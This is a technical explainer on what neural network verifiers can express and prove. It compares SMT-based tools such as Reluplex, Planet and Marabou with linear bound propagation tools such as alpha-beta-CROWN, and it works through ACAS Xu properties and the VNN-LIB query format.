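# What neural network verifiers can be asked to prove: specifications under SMT solving and linear bound propagation

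## What is a verification specification, and how do the two kinds of verifier check it?

Neural network verification uses automated reasoning to prove that a trained neural network meets a stated requirement on every input from some set, or to find an input on which it fails. Engineers want a proof when a network steers an aircraft or controls a power grid, because a proof covers infinitely many inputs and testing covers only those somebody tries. Two of the earliest dedicated verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, appeared in 2017 and grew out of SMT solving. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a Boolean combination of constraints, such as linear inequalities over the real numbers, has a solution. Most of the leading tools since then use linear bound propagation instead, which computes linear functions of the input that provably lie below and above the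 network's output. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the 2021 round of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, rate the combination of such bounds with systematic case-splitting as the most effective current approach. They report that the best verifiers can check robustness to small input changes in networks of more than a million neurons.

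Moving from SMT solving to linear bound propagation made verification faster, but it also changed the form of question a verifier handles natively. An SMT solver accepts any combination of "and", "or" and "not" over its constraints. Linear bound propagation natively checks only whether a single expression stays positive over a box, which is an input set where each input has its own interval, independent of the others. Some properties might therefore have become hard or impossible to state. Finding out requires a precise account of what a property is and what each kind of verifier does with it.

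### Specifications and queries

For a verifier, a network is a function f that takes m real numbers to n real numbers. It applies its layers in turn. A typical layer multiplies by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector, and then applies a nonlinear activation function to each coordinate, very often ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A specification, or property, has the form

for all x in X, P(f(x))

where X is a set of inputs and P is a condition on the outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the same thing as an implication from a precondition on the inputs to a postcondition on the outputs; X is then the set of inputs that satisfy the precondition. (The f in the formula works on real numbers, while the deployed program rounds. Manino and colleagues warn that the discrepancy is large enough to invalidate many proofs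 about the idealised function.)

One example of a specification is local robustness, which requires a classifier to give the same answer when the input changes slightly. X is the set of images in which every pixel is within ε of its value in a given image, and P requires the score of the correct class c to exceed the score of every other class. With ten classes, P consists of nine inequalities joined by "and". Another example comes from ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that is, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, the oldest benchmark in the field. Each network takes five measurements of an intruding aircraft and scores five possible advisories. Property 3 requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. This means that at least one of the other four advisories must score better than "clear of conflict",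 though it can be a different one for different inputs. The property is therefore disjunctive, with four inequalities joined by "or".

No verifier can go through X point by point, so it looks for a violation instead. It receives a query:

is there an x in X such that P(f(x)) is false?

If no x satisfies the query (it is unsatisfiable, or "unsat"), the specification holds. Any x that does satisfy it is a counterexample. The condition that x lies in X goes into the query unchanged. Only P is negated, which swaps "and" with "or" and strict inequalities with non-strict ones. The robustness query has a solution if any other class reaches the score of c, so it splits into nine separate queries, all of which must be unsat. The query for Property 3 cannot be split this way, because it has a solution only if "clear of conflict" ranks at least as well as all four other advisories at the same input.

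VNN-LIB, the common text format for such problems, accepts only queries, so whoever writes the file has to negate the property by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that fixes ten inputs at zero and asserts that output 0 is at most output 1. The property under test is the opposite, that output 0 is larger than output 1. The documentation of α,β-CROWN instead states the conditions that ought to hold, so the same property can be an "or" in that documentation and an "and" in a VNN-LIB file. In what follows, "and" and "or" describe the specification unless the sentence names the query.

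### How an SMT solver handles the query

An SMT solver first replaces each inequality (each "atom") with a Boolean variable, which leaves a purely logical formula, and starts choosing truth values that satisfy this formula. The chosen values determine a list of inequalities that must all hold together, and a second program, the theory solver, checks whether any real numbers satisfy the list. For linear arithmetic, the theory solver uses linear programming. If no numbers satisfy the list, the SMT solver adds a clause that rules out the conflicting combination, backtracks, and chooses differently. This procedure is usually called DPLL(T). It can handle any nesting of "and" and "or" because the theory solver receives only a plain conjunction of inequalities.

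A ReLU fits the scheme because it is an "or": either z is positive and the output equals z, or z is not positive and the output is 0. The algorithm treats an "or" inside the network the same way as an "or" in the property. The difficulty is that a network with k undecided ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ combinations of cases. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, describe how Reluplex and Planet moved these choices from the Boolean search into the theory solver, which split on a neuron only on demand. In their view, this gave up clause learning, which is what lets SMT solvers scale.

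Their own tool, NeuralSAT, puts the neurons back into the Boolean search, and they show it at work on a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−2, 2], and computes

x₃ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)

x₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

x₅ = −x₃ + x₄ − 1

The specification is x₅ ≤ 0, so the query adds x₅ > 0. The solver first assumes that neuron x₄ is off. Then x₅ = −x₃ − 1, which is at most −1. This contradicts x₅ > 0, so x₄ must be on. In that case x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, and the theory solver deduces that x₃ is at least 0.5, so x₃ must be on too. Fixing both activations makes the network linear. Its output is x₅ = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, whose largest value on the box is −0.5. This also contradicts x₅ > 0, and no cases remain, so the solver returns unsat.

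The two kinds of verifier overlap, since NeuralSAT's theory solver relies on linear bounds for its deductions. But the division is standard. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, covers DPLL modulo theories in one part and abstraction-based verification, which includes linear bounds, in another.

### How linear bound propagation works

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on the tool, state its task as proving

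F(x) > 0 for all x in a box B

where F is any function built from operations that the tool supports. For robustness, F is the margin between the correct class and one competitor. Since a margin is a difference of two outputs, one can get it by subtracting two rows of the last weight matrix, and the network then has a single output. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, remark that most properties in earlier work were Boolean expressions over linear conditions of this kind. (They ask for F ≥ 0, others for F > 0; the difference matters only when the minimum is exactly zero.)

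If F were linear, its minimum over the box would be trivial to find. The method therefore replaces each nonlinear operation by a pair of linear functions, one below it and one above: a linear relaxation. Suppose the value z entering a ReLU lies between l and u. If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0. If l ≥ 0, the output is always z. In both cases the replacement is exact. Only when l < 0 < u, in which case the literature calls the neuron unstable, does something get lost:

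αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two end points of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a correct bound, though some slopes give better bounds than others.

The verifier then works backward from the output. It starts with F as a linear function of the last hidden layer and substitutes. Where a neuron has a positive coefficient, it inserts the lower line, because F then gets smaller; where the coefficient is negative, it inserts the upper line. The weights of the layer before are linear already, so they simply multiply through. Layer by layer this ends in a statement about the inputs alone:

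F(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ + b, for all x in B

Because the intervals of a box are independent, the right-hand side can be minimised one input at a time, without search or a solver. Each input takes the lower end of its interval if its coefficient aᵢ is positive and the upper end if aᵢ is negative. This is why these tools favour boxes. The minimum also has a closed form when X is a ball around a point in one of the usual norms.

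The relaxation needs l and u for every unstable neuron, which the verifier gets by running the same backward pass with that neuron treated as the output. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CROWN, gives the running time as polynomial, O(m²n³) for m layers of n neurons. It reports that CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons, whereas Reluplex could take several hours for one with 300. However, CROWN computed only a lower bound on the smallest change that alters the network's answer, while Reluplex computed its exact size.

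In Duong's small network, whether the pass proves the specification depends on the slope α. The specification x₅ ≤ 0 becomes F = x₃ − x₄ + 1 ≥ 0. The value entering x₃ lies in [−0.5, 2.5] and the value entering x₄ in [−4, 2], so both neurons are unstable. The pass replaces x₃ with its lower line, which has slope α, because its coefficient in F is positive, and replaces x₄ with its upper line because its coefficient is negative. With α = 1 the result is F ≥ −(5/6)x₁ + (1/6)x₂ + 1, whose minimum over the box is −1/6. This is too low to prove the property, although the true minimum of F is 0.5. With α = 2/3 the result is F ≥ −(2/3)x₁ + 2/3, whose minimum is exactly 0, so a single pass proves the property without any case distinction. The rule that Zhang and colleagues proposed sets α to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 if |l| is larger. It gives α = 1 here, and the proof fails.

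A still smaller example makes plain why the slopes have to suit one another. Take

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x in [−1, 1]

The output y is the absolute value of x, so its minimum is 0. Both neurons are unstable. Lower slopes of 1/2 and 1/2 give y ≥ x/2 − x/2 = 0, the best possible bound. Slopes of 1 and 0 give y ≥ x, and the minimum of x over the box is −1. All four lower lines are valid, but the bound depends on how they are combined, and any two equal slopes give 0. Zhang's rule chooses 1 and 1 here and gets 0, but on the wider interval [−1, 2] it chooses 1 and 0, and the bound drops to −1 again. A rule that sets each neuron's slope separately cannot account for this interaction. Xu and colleagues therefore treat all the slopes as adjustable parameters and improve the final bound by gradient ascent. Better slopes in early layers also tighten l and u in later layers, so the tuned bound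 can be tighter than the one from a linear program that holds those ranges fixed.

### When the bound is inconclusive

A positive lower bound proves the property, but a negative one is inconclusive because the network may violate the property or the relaxation may be too loose. Verifiers then use branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases, bounds each one, and splits any case whose bound is still negative. They stop when they have proved every case, found a counterexample, or run out of time.

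In the last example, if the slopes are stuck at 1 and 0, the lower bound of −1 is too weak to prove the property y > −1/2. Splitting the input box at zero solves this. On [0, 1], the first ReLU is always active and the second always inactive, so y equals x and the lower bound is 0. By symmetry, the bound on the other half is also 0. Both bounds are exact, and together they prove the property. Li and colleagues describe this method of splitting the input box for control problems. The pieces are also boxes, their relaxations are tighter, and a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of them at once.

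The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which rules the method out for images. Verifiers for image classifiers usually split on neurons instead, into one case where a ReLU is active and one where it isn't. In the case where the first ReLU is active (x ≥ 0) and the second is inactive, the network is linear, y = x, and needs no relaxation. But the backward pass still minimises x over the whole box from −1 to 1 and reports −1, because the condition x ≥ 0 isn't part of the box. Splitting every neuron doesn't help. Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with these bounds alone is incomplete, because it loses the constraints that define a case and so can't detect when a case contains no inputs. They call a linear programming solver when the search gets stuck. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a method that takes less computation, adding the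 missing constraint to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the example, x − βx can never exceed x as long as x ≥ 0, so its minimum over the box is a valid lower bound, and setting β = 1 raises that bound from −1 to 0.

With such repairs, the method becomes a complete verifier for ReLU networks. Given unlimited time and exact arithmetic, it settles every query in its class, but its worst-case running time is still exponential, as it is for SMT solvers. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries a single pass of bounds, and only then branches. If its budget runs out, it reports the result as unknown.

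### Four questions to ask of any property

"The verifier can't handle this property" may mean several things, and it helps to keep them apart:

1. Can the format write it?
2. Does the tool read it?
3. Can someone rewrite it exactly as a bounding problem, F(x) > 0 over a box, or as a set of such problems?
4. Does the verifier then prove it?

Whether a format can express a property, whether a given tool can read the file, and whether the verifier can bound the resulting problem are separate questions. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal syntax, and Roy and colleagues report that solvers implemented mutually incompatible variants of it, so a file that one tool accepts may be unreadable to another. That version also had no way to mention two networks in one query, so people who wanted to compare two networks first merged them into a single model file, which gave the verifier a problem it could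 bound.

A rewriting is exact if the new problem is provable in principle when, and only when, the original property is true. Li and colleagues discuss controller stability conditions that need to hold only inside a curved region. One could instead check the condition on an entire box around that region. Success would prove the original property, but the larger claim is often false where the original is true, and the check then fails however tight the bounds are. By contrast, the property y > −1/2 needed no rewriting, and a single pass with slopes of 1 and 0 still could not prove it.

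## Did SMT-based neural network verifiers offer richer specifications in practice?

People who worry that linear bound propagation narrowed what can be specified assume that users of SMT-based verifiers could specify more. Whether they could depends on whether "verifier" means the logic, in which a solver accepts any Boolean combination of linear constraints, the narrower theory that a specialised solver such as Reluplex or Planet implemented, or the program that people downloaded. The logic allowed rich specifications from the start, but for several years the programs let users express much less.

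### What the logic can state

General-purpose SMT solvers such as Z3, CVC4 and Yices share an input language called SMT-LIB, and a neural network fits into it easily. Each neuron becomes a real-valued variable, each weighted sum becomes a linear equation, and each ReLU takes one line. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote y = ReLU(x) as

`(assert (= y (ite (>= x 0) x 0)))`

where "ite" stands for "if-then-else". The network is then just a list of equations, and a user can add further constraints on any of the variables. A constraint may nest "and" and "or" to any depth. It may tie one input to another, or an input to an output, or it may mention a neuron in the middle of the network. It may even mention a second network, since a second network only adds more equations over more variables. The main restriction is linearity: a formula may multiply a variable by a constant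 but not by another variable. Katz and colleagues also leave out quantifiers, so their formulas can ask whether a bad input exists, but not whether every input of one kind has a matching input of another kind.

General solvers could read such files but seldom solved the queries in them. Katz and colleagues tested solvers on eight queries about two ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLUs, and allowed four hours per query. CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Yices and MathSat, another SMT solver, solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic, which is usually at least ten times slower than floating point.

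These eight queries were very simple. Each tested whether one output could reach a given constant, which bound propagation handles natively. The properties had no Boolean structure, so the solvers failed because of the ReLUs. In 2017, someone could have written a far more elaborate property in SMT-LIB, but would have had little hope of getting an answer on a network of this size.

Earlier work had the same difficulty with smaller networks. Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 method replaced sigmoid activations, which are smooth curves, with piecewise linear approximations and passed the result to an off-the-shelf SMT solver. If the solver found a counterexample that existed only because of the approximation, the method refined the approximation and tried again. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, reports that their networks had 6 nodes, and Katz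 and colleagues report that the pair's 2012 follow-up work was limited to 20 hidden nodes. Ehlers also describes a study by Scheibler and colleagues, who extended a solver for nonlinear constraints to check a pendulum controller and found 26 nodes already challenging.

### Planet and Reluplex worked on conjunctions

A specialised solver could be faster, but it did not necessarily support the full logic. In 2017, Huang and colleagues built a verifier on an SMT solver and used it only to check local robustness. Ehlers notes that it did not support general properties. The verifier also replaced the infinitely many inputs near a given input with a finite set of points. Katz and colleagues object that its proofs therefore hold only if those points faithfully represent all the inputs between them.

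Ehlers's verifier, Planet, was more general. It takes a network f and a set of linear constraints on the inputs x and outputs y, and looks for values that satisfy every constraint together with y = f(x), or concludes that none exist. Since every constraint has to hold, the query is a conjunction. Ehlers calls such specifications convex, because the points that satisfy a conjunction of linear inequalities form a convex set. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) likewise describes Planet as a tool for convex input-output properties. Ehlers adds that the restriction is for simplicity. Users who need another Boolean combination can build it into the network themselves, as an extra output that is non-negative exactly when the combination is true.

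Planet did, however, support a variety of queries that could be written as conjunctions. Ehlers tested it on a 1,341-node network that classifies handwritten digits. One query was for an image that the network scores as a 2 by a margin of at least δ over every other digit. Planet found such an image for δ = 30 in 33 minutes, proved in under five minutes that none exists for δ = 50, and timed out after four hours for δ = 35. Other queries tested whether noise could make the network classify an image of a 3 as a 4. When each pixel, except those near the border, could change by up to 8% of the brightness range, Planet proved in under two minutes that this was impossible, but it timed out when the limit was 12%.

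Ehlers then tried a different noise model, meant to resemble stains on scanned paper. It puts no limit on how much a single pixel changes, but the noise on neighbouring pixels may differ by at most 5%. Because this constraint ties the inputs to one another, the input set is a polytope (a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities) rather than a box. Planet proved in nine minutes that no noise of this kind turns the 3 into a 4. Any box around the same set has to let pixels near the centre vary widely and independently of their neighbours, and Planet had already failed on a box of ±12%. So in 2017 an SMT-based tool proved a property of practical interest that can't be passed directly to a verifier that takes only boxes.

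The reason is that bound propagation minimises its final linear function one input at a time, so it needs the inputs to be independent, while Planet passes its relaxation to a linear programming solver, which can take another inequality on the inputs as an extra row. The two methods are otherwise similar. Both use the same upper line for each ReLU, but Planet keeps both lower lines, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, while the backward pass in bound propagation has to choose one slope. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) classes Planet as SMT-based and in the same passage describes this linear approximation as its bounding method. The approximation also helped other solvers. On Ehlers's 500 queries about a small collision-prediction network, Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical until Ehlers added Planet's linear constraints to their input. With those constraints,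 Gurobi was usually a little faster than Planet.

Reluplex extends linear arithmetic with one predicate, ReLU(x, y), which is true when y = max(0, x). Its rules operate on conjunctions of linear inequalities and ReLU predicates. Katz and colleagues correctly explain that the standard DPLL(T) machinery can turn these rules into a decision procedure for arbitrary formulas, but their implementation was a proof of concept with a linear programming engine, a Reluplex engine and what they call a simple SMT core, which managed case splits. They do not describe a way for users to supply a formula. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which applies the approach to convolutional networks, still describes networks and their properties as conjunctions of linear formulas and ReLU constraints.

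### How the ACAS Xu properties fit into conjunctions

A verifier that accepts only conjunctions can often still check disjunctive properties, because the solver receives the negation of the property. The conclusion of Property 3 of ACAS Xu is an "or", so its query is a single conjunction. A property that joins its conditions by "and" needs several queries. For example, "the network advises strong right" fails if any of the four other advisories scores better, so checking it takes four separate queries.

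The table applies this to all ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested. The number of conjunctive queries per network follows from the properties' formal definitions. The advisory with the lowest score is the best, and COC stands for "clear of conflict".

| Property | What must hold | Conjunctive queries per network | Result with Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | COC scores at most 1500 | 1 | proved on 41 networks, timeout on 4 |
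| 2 | COC is not the worst advisory | 1 | proved on 1 network, violated on 35 |
| 3, 4 | COC is not the best advisory | 1 | proved on 42 networks each |
| 5, 9, 10 | one named advisory is the best | 4 | proved on 1 network each |
| 6 | COC is the best, for an intruder to either side | 8 | proved on 1 network |
| 7 | neither strong turn is the best | 2 | timeout on 1 network |
| 8 | "weak left" or COC is the best | 3 | violated on 1 network |

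Property 6 needs eight queries because its input condition contains an "or". The angle to the intruder lies either between 0.7 and π or between −π and −0.7, which gives two boxes with four queries each. Property 8, the most intricate of the ten, fails when some advisory scores lower than "weak left" and some advisory, possibly a different one, scores lower than COC. Multiplying this out gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. Three queries are enough, though, because if neither "weak left" nor COC has the lowest score, one of the other three advisories must score lower than both. Katz and colleagues don't say whether they ran such cases as separate queries or let the SMT core split them. Either way, these ten properties, which are among the best known in the field, need only conjunctions and a short list of cases.

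The running times don't rise with the complexity of the Boolean structure either. Property 1 has a single inequality as its conclusion, and Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network on which it succeeded. Property 3 has an "or" of four inequalities and took about 11 minutes per network. The size of the input set probably explains the difference. Property 1 leaves both angles free, while Property 3 covers a narrow cone straight ahead. Property 6 covers large regions on both sides of the aircraft and took 50 hours on one network.

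The most ambitious property in the paper is global robustness. It requires that, for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂ that differ by at most δ in each coordinate, each output differ by at most ε, whereas local robustness concerns only inputs near one given point. Global robustness is a relational property, meaning that it compares several runs of a network. Katz and colleagues encode it with two copies of the network, one taking x₁ as input and the other x₂, and with linear inequalities that keep the two inputs within δ of each other in each coordinate. The encoding uses only linear inequalities and ReLUs, so the theory needs no extension. Solving is harder, however, because two copies have twice as many ReLUs and the inputs range over the whole domain instead of a small neighbourhood. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks, and left larger ones to future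 work.

### What a user could enter

The theory behind Reluplex, then, covered conjunctions over any number of network copies. A person who downloaded Reluplex met something narrower. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, a framework that translates properties between verifiers and rewrites those that a verifier doesn't support, listed the input formats of 13 tools. Grouped by how a user enters a property, their list looks like this:

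| How a user enters a property | SMT-based tools | Other tools |
|---|---|---|
| in the verifier's own source code | Reluplex | Neurify |
| in a text file (RLV format) | Planet | BaB, BaBSB |
| through a Python or Julia interface | Marabou | DeepPoly, DeepZono, RefinePoly, RefineZono, MIPVerify, nnenum, VeriNet |

The SMT-based verifiers are spread across this table, whereas they would cluster at one end if they had offered the richer interface. Reluplex shares its row with Neurify, a tool based on linear bounds. Planet used the same file format as two branch-and-bound tools. Marabou had a programming interface, but so did DeepPoly, whose analysis is much the same as CROWN's.

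Shriver and colleagues illustrate what hard-coded properties mean for users with a network that classifies pictures of clothing. The property to check is that whenever the network answers "coat", the score for "pullover" is no lower than the score for "sneaker". To check this with Neurify, a user has to write code for the linear constraints and recompile the verifier. MIPVerify, which encodes the network as a mixed-integer program, can't handle the property as it stands, because it is built to check local robustness. Reluplex users were in the same position as Neurify users. Reluplex was open source, so someone who knew C++ and the solver's internal data structures could set up any conjunction of linear constraints, but it had no specification language.

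It also made the properties hard to share. At first, the ACAS Xu properties existed only in Reluplex's source code. Other researchers rewrote them as RLV files for BaB and BaBSB, and then in source code again for RefineZono. By 2021, no one else had used a driving benchmark released with Neurify, which Shriver and colleagues attribute to its format.

Marabou, which the Reluplex group and others wrote from scratch and released in 2019, was the first of this family with a proper interface for specifying properties. Users could still compile a property into the solver, but they could also write it in a text file or assemble it in Python. (The DNNV list mentions only the Python route.) The text format was limited. PV3's *Marabou*, an entry in a catalogue of verification tools, describes a property written this way as an inequality over input and output variables. At first, the only nonlinear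 constraints Marabou handled were ReLU and maximum.

Researchers in this group did not always feel the need for more. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, a method that shrinks a network before passing it to Marabou, assume that the network has one output y and that the query is y > c for some constant c. They argue that this costs little, because a few additional neurons can encode properties with arbitrary Boolean structure. For example, "y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃" holds exactly when

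ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(y₂ − y₃) > 0

The right-hand network is slightly larger, and the query about it is a single inequality. So by 2019 people working on an SMT-based verifier were choosing to reduce their queries to a comparison between one number and a threshold, the form that bound propagation requires.

### What Marabou and general SMT solvers accept today

Marabou has since become much more permissive. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe a tool that reads ONNX network files and VNN-LIB property files, as its competitors do. It also has a query format of its own, which lists linear and nonlinear constraints without requiring that they come from a network file. From Python or C++, a user can add any linear constraint on any variable. To ask whether the first output can be at most half of the second, one writes

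`Q.addConstraint(Var(Y[0]) <= 0.5 * Var(Y[1]))`

Marabou 2.0 also supports "or", through constraints in disjunctive normal form: groups of inequalities are joined by "or", and the inequalities within each group are joined by "and". Any Boolean combination of linear inequalities can be written this way, though the number of groups can grow exponentially, as the 16 combinations of Property 8 suggest. The solver is complete for these constraints and for ReLU, maximum, absolute value, sign and rounding. It also accepts sigmoid, softmax and the product of two variables, but is not guaranteed to eventually return an answer for them.

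Wu and colleagues list what people have done with this freedom:

- Amir and colleagues looked for infinite loops in a robot's navigation. They chained k copies of the control network, each copy feeding the next through a model of the robot's movement, and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops that gradient-based search had missed, and some of them later showed up in the real robot.
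- Geng and colleagues studied whether a particular pattern of active and inactive neurons guarantees a particular answer. To state that a hidden ReLU is active, one sets the lower bound of its input to zero.
- Another group checked Decima, a network that schedules computing jobs, for a fairness property: no user should get a job scheduled earlier by misreporting what it needs. The ONNX format has trouble representing Decima's graph-based architecture, so the researchers entered it by hand as constraints. Marabou proved the property for most of the job profiles they examined and found violations in some.

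General SMT solvers still accept everything they accepted in 2017, including SMT-LIB files that encode each ReLU as an if-then-else and add constraints with arbitrary Boolean structure. SMT-LIB also has logics with quantifiers, and some solvers support nonlinear arithmetic (dReal handles functions such as sine and exponential up to a numerical tolerance). The timings reported by Katz and colleagues are old, and newer solver versions would presumably be faster, but each if-then-else still adds a case distinction for the solver to handle.

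### Was the richer language ever in use?

One can read this history as a loss. SMT-LIB could express nested conditions, linked inputs and several networks at once. The Reluplex rules fitted into a framework for arbitrary formulas, so supporting a full specification language only needed engineering. Then the field moved to tools that bound one expression over a box, and that engineering mostly didn't happen. Vehicle, a language for stating properties of systems that contain neural networks, offers some support for this view. Its designers made Marabou the default verifier because, as Wu and colleagues put it, its syntax is richer and more flexible than that of more specialised verifiers. Three of those designers also co-wrote *Marabou 2.0*, so this isn't an outside opinion, but they did need a tool that could accept what their language produces.

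One can equally argue that SMT-based verifiers offered little extra expressiveness in practice. The general solvers had a rich specification language but timed out on single inequalities about networks of 300 ReLUs. The specialised solver that could handle those networks had no specification language, so checking a new property meant editing source code, as with Neurify. Its most demanding property, global robustness, worked only on small networks. Planet did read properties from a text file, but it accepted only conjunctions, and users had to handle any other Boolean structure themselves.

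SMT-based verifiers do not seem to have offered richer Boolean structure in practice. Planet and Reluplex took conjunctions, and their users handled an "or" in the query by listing cases or adding neurons, neither of which needs an SMT solver.

The case that SMT-based verifiers offered richer specifications in practice is stronger for constraints that tie variables together. In 2017, Planet proved a property with linked pixels on a network with more than a thousand nodes. Most applications of Marabou also use such constraints. The robot loop needs an equation between the first state and the last, and the activation patterns need access to hidden neurons. These applications need a tool that lets its user write a linear constraint between any two variables, but they don't need elaborate combinations of "and" and "or". A verifier that accepts only a box and an output expression has no obvious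 place for such a constraint.

A verifier can combine linear bounds with a permissive interface. Marabou 2.0 runs the CROWN analysis by default whenever its search reaches a new state. It identifies which of the user's constraints form a layered network, even when the user never supplied a network file, and propagates bounds through that network. For the robot loop, it recovers the whole chain of k copies as one long network. Marabou is slower than α,β-CROWN, though not severely so, and much of the difference may come from hardware. At VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou solved 594 instances on ordinary processors and came second to α,β-CROWN, which solved 721 with the help of graphics processors. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is larger on large networks.

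## What do the VNN-LIB format and the tools that read it accept?

Since 2021, every tool that enters VNN-COMP has had to read the network from an ONNX file and the query from a VNN-LIB file. A verifier's own interface may allow more, as Marabou's does, but anyone who wants to run several verifiers on one problem has to write the query in VNN-LIB. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti et al., 2023) describes version 1.0 as ONNX for the network plus SMT-LIB for the property. In principle, users could therefore use much of the language of general SMT solvers, but most tools read only a small part of it. Version 2.0, released in December 2025, gave the format a proper definition and added several kinds of query that could not be written in version 1.0.

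### An ACAS Xu query in version 1.0

The following version 1.0 query encodes Property 3 of ACAS Xu, which says that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The bounds have six decimal places, and text after a semicolon is a comment.

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)  ; distance to the intruder
(declare-const X_1 Real)  ; direction of the intruder
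(declare-const X_2 Real)  ; heading of the intruder
(declare-const X_3 Real)  ; own speed
(declare-const X_4 Real)  ; speed of the intruder
(declare-const Y_0 Real)  ; score of "clear of conflict"
(declare-const Y_1 Real)  ; scores of the four turns
(declare-const Y_2 Real)
(declare-const Y_3 Real)
(declare-const Y_4 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 -0.303531))
(assert (<= X_0 -0.298553))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.009549))
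(assert (<= X_1 0.009549))
(assert (>= X_2 0.493380))
(assert (<= X_2 0.5))
(assert (>= X_3 0.3))
(assert (<= X_3 0.5))
(assert (>= X_4 0.3))
(assert (<= X_4 0.5))

(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

The first ten lines declare the variables. By convention, X_0 to X_4 are the network's inputs and Y_0 to Y_4 are its outputs. The query doesn't specify a network file, so it can be used with many networks. In the organisers' report on the latest competition, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe how ten ACAS Xu queries and 45 networks make 186 problems. Four of the queries run on every network, and the other six run on one network each.

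The next ten lines give every input a lower and an upper bound, which makes the input set a box. SMT-LIB puts the operator before its arguments, so the first line means X_0 ≥ −0.303531. X_0 is a scaled distance. The network's developers subtract about 19,791 from the distance in feet and divide by 60,261, so a range of 1,500 to 1,800 feet becomes −0.3035 to −0.2986. Nothing that the verifier reads records this scaling, and a mistake in it would lead to a valid proof of the wrong property. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for writing specifications and passing them to several verifiers, and criticises VNN-LIB for leaving out such transformations. The remaining bounds place the intruder within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, on a nearly opposite heading, with both aircraft flying fast.

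The last four lines describe the violation. Separate assertions must all hold, and a lower score is better, so these lines together require "clear of conflict" to score at least as well as each of the four turns.

Property 8 (either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" is the best advisory) needs an "or" in its query. With Y_1 as the score of "weak left", its output condition is

```
(assert (or
  (and (<= Y_2 Y_0) (<= Y_2 Y_1))
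  (and (<= Y_3 Y_0) (<= Y_3 Y_1))
  (and (<= Y_4 Y_0) (<= Y_4 Y_1))))
```

VNN-LIB thus combines the property's three conjunctive queries into a single assertion. (Both examples count a tie as a violation.)

### Does version 1.0 allow "or" and arithmetic?

Published accounts disagree about what VNN-LIB can express. Alberti and colleagues write that it restricts specifications to conjunctions of linear constraints. Their formula for a specification is narrower still. It confines each input and output to an interval and requires one output to be no higher than certain others. Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same connectives, comparisons and arithmetic operations as version 1.0, and their grammar for 2.0 includes "or", addition and multiplication. Ladner and colleagues differ from both on arithmetic, since they list linear arithmetic constraints among the things version 1.0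 could not express.

Alberti and colleagues are mistaken about "or". Demarchi and colleagues tell users to write several safe output zones as a disjunction. Ladner and colleagues report that competition queries consist of an "or" of "and"s, over both inputs and outputs, and that robustness is one case that needs the "or". VNN-COMP includes both robustness and Property 3. Because negation swaps "and" with "or", a language with only conjunctions would exclude one of the two, whether the restriction applied to the property or to its negation.

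The dispute over arithmetic is harder to settle, because version 1.0 had no grammar that one could look up. Demarchi and colleagues rely on SMT-LIB, which has sums and products, and their graphical editor, CoCoNet, lets a user enter generic SMT constraints. By that standard, version 1.0 allows arithmetic. But people who wrote benchmarks did not count on it. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, which concerns a controller for taxiing aircraft, the output must stay within a margin of a linear function of the inputs:

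Ax + b + l ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + u

This is an ordinary linear constraint. The paper cites "the VNN-LIB limitation" as the reason for changing the network instead, so that it passes its inputs through to the output and computes the linear function there.

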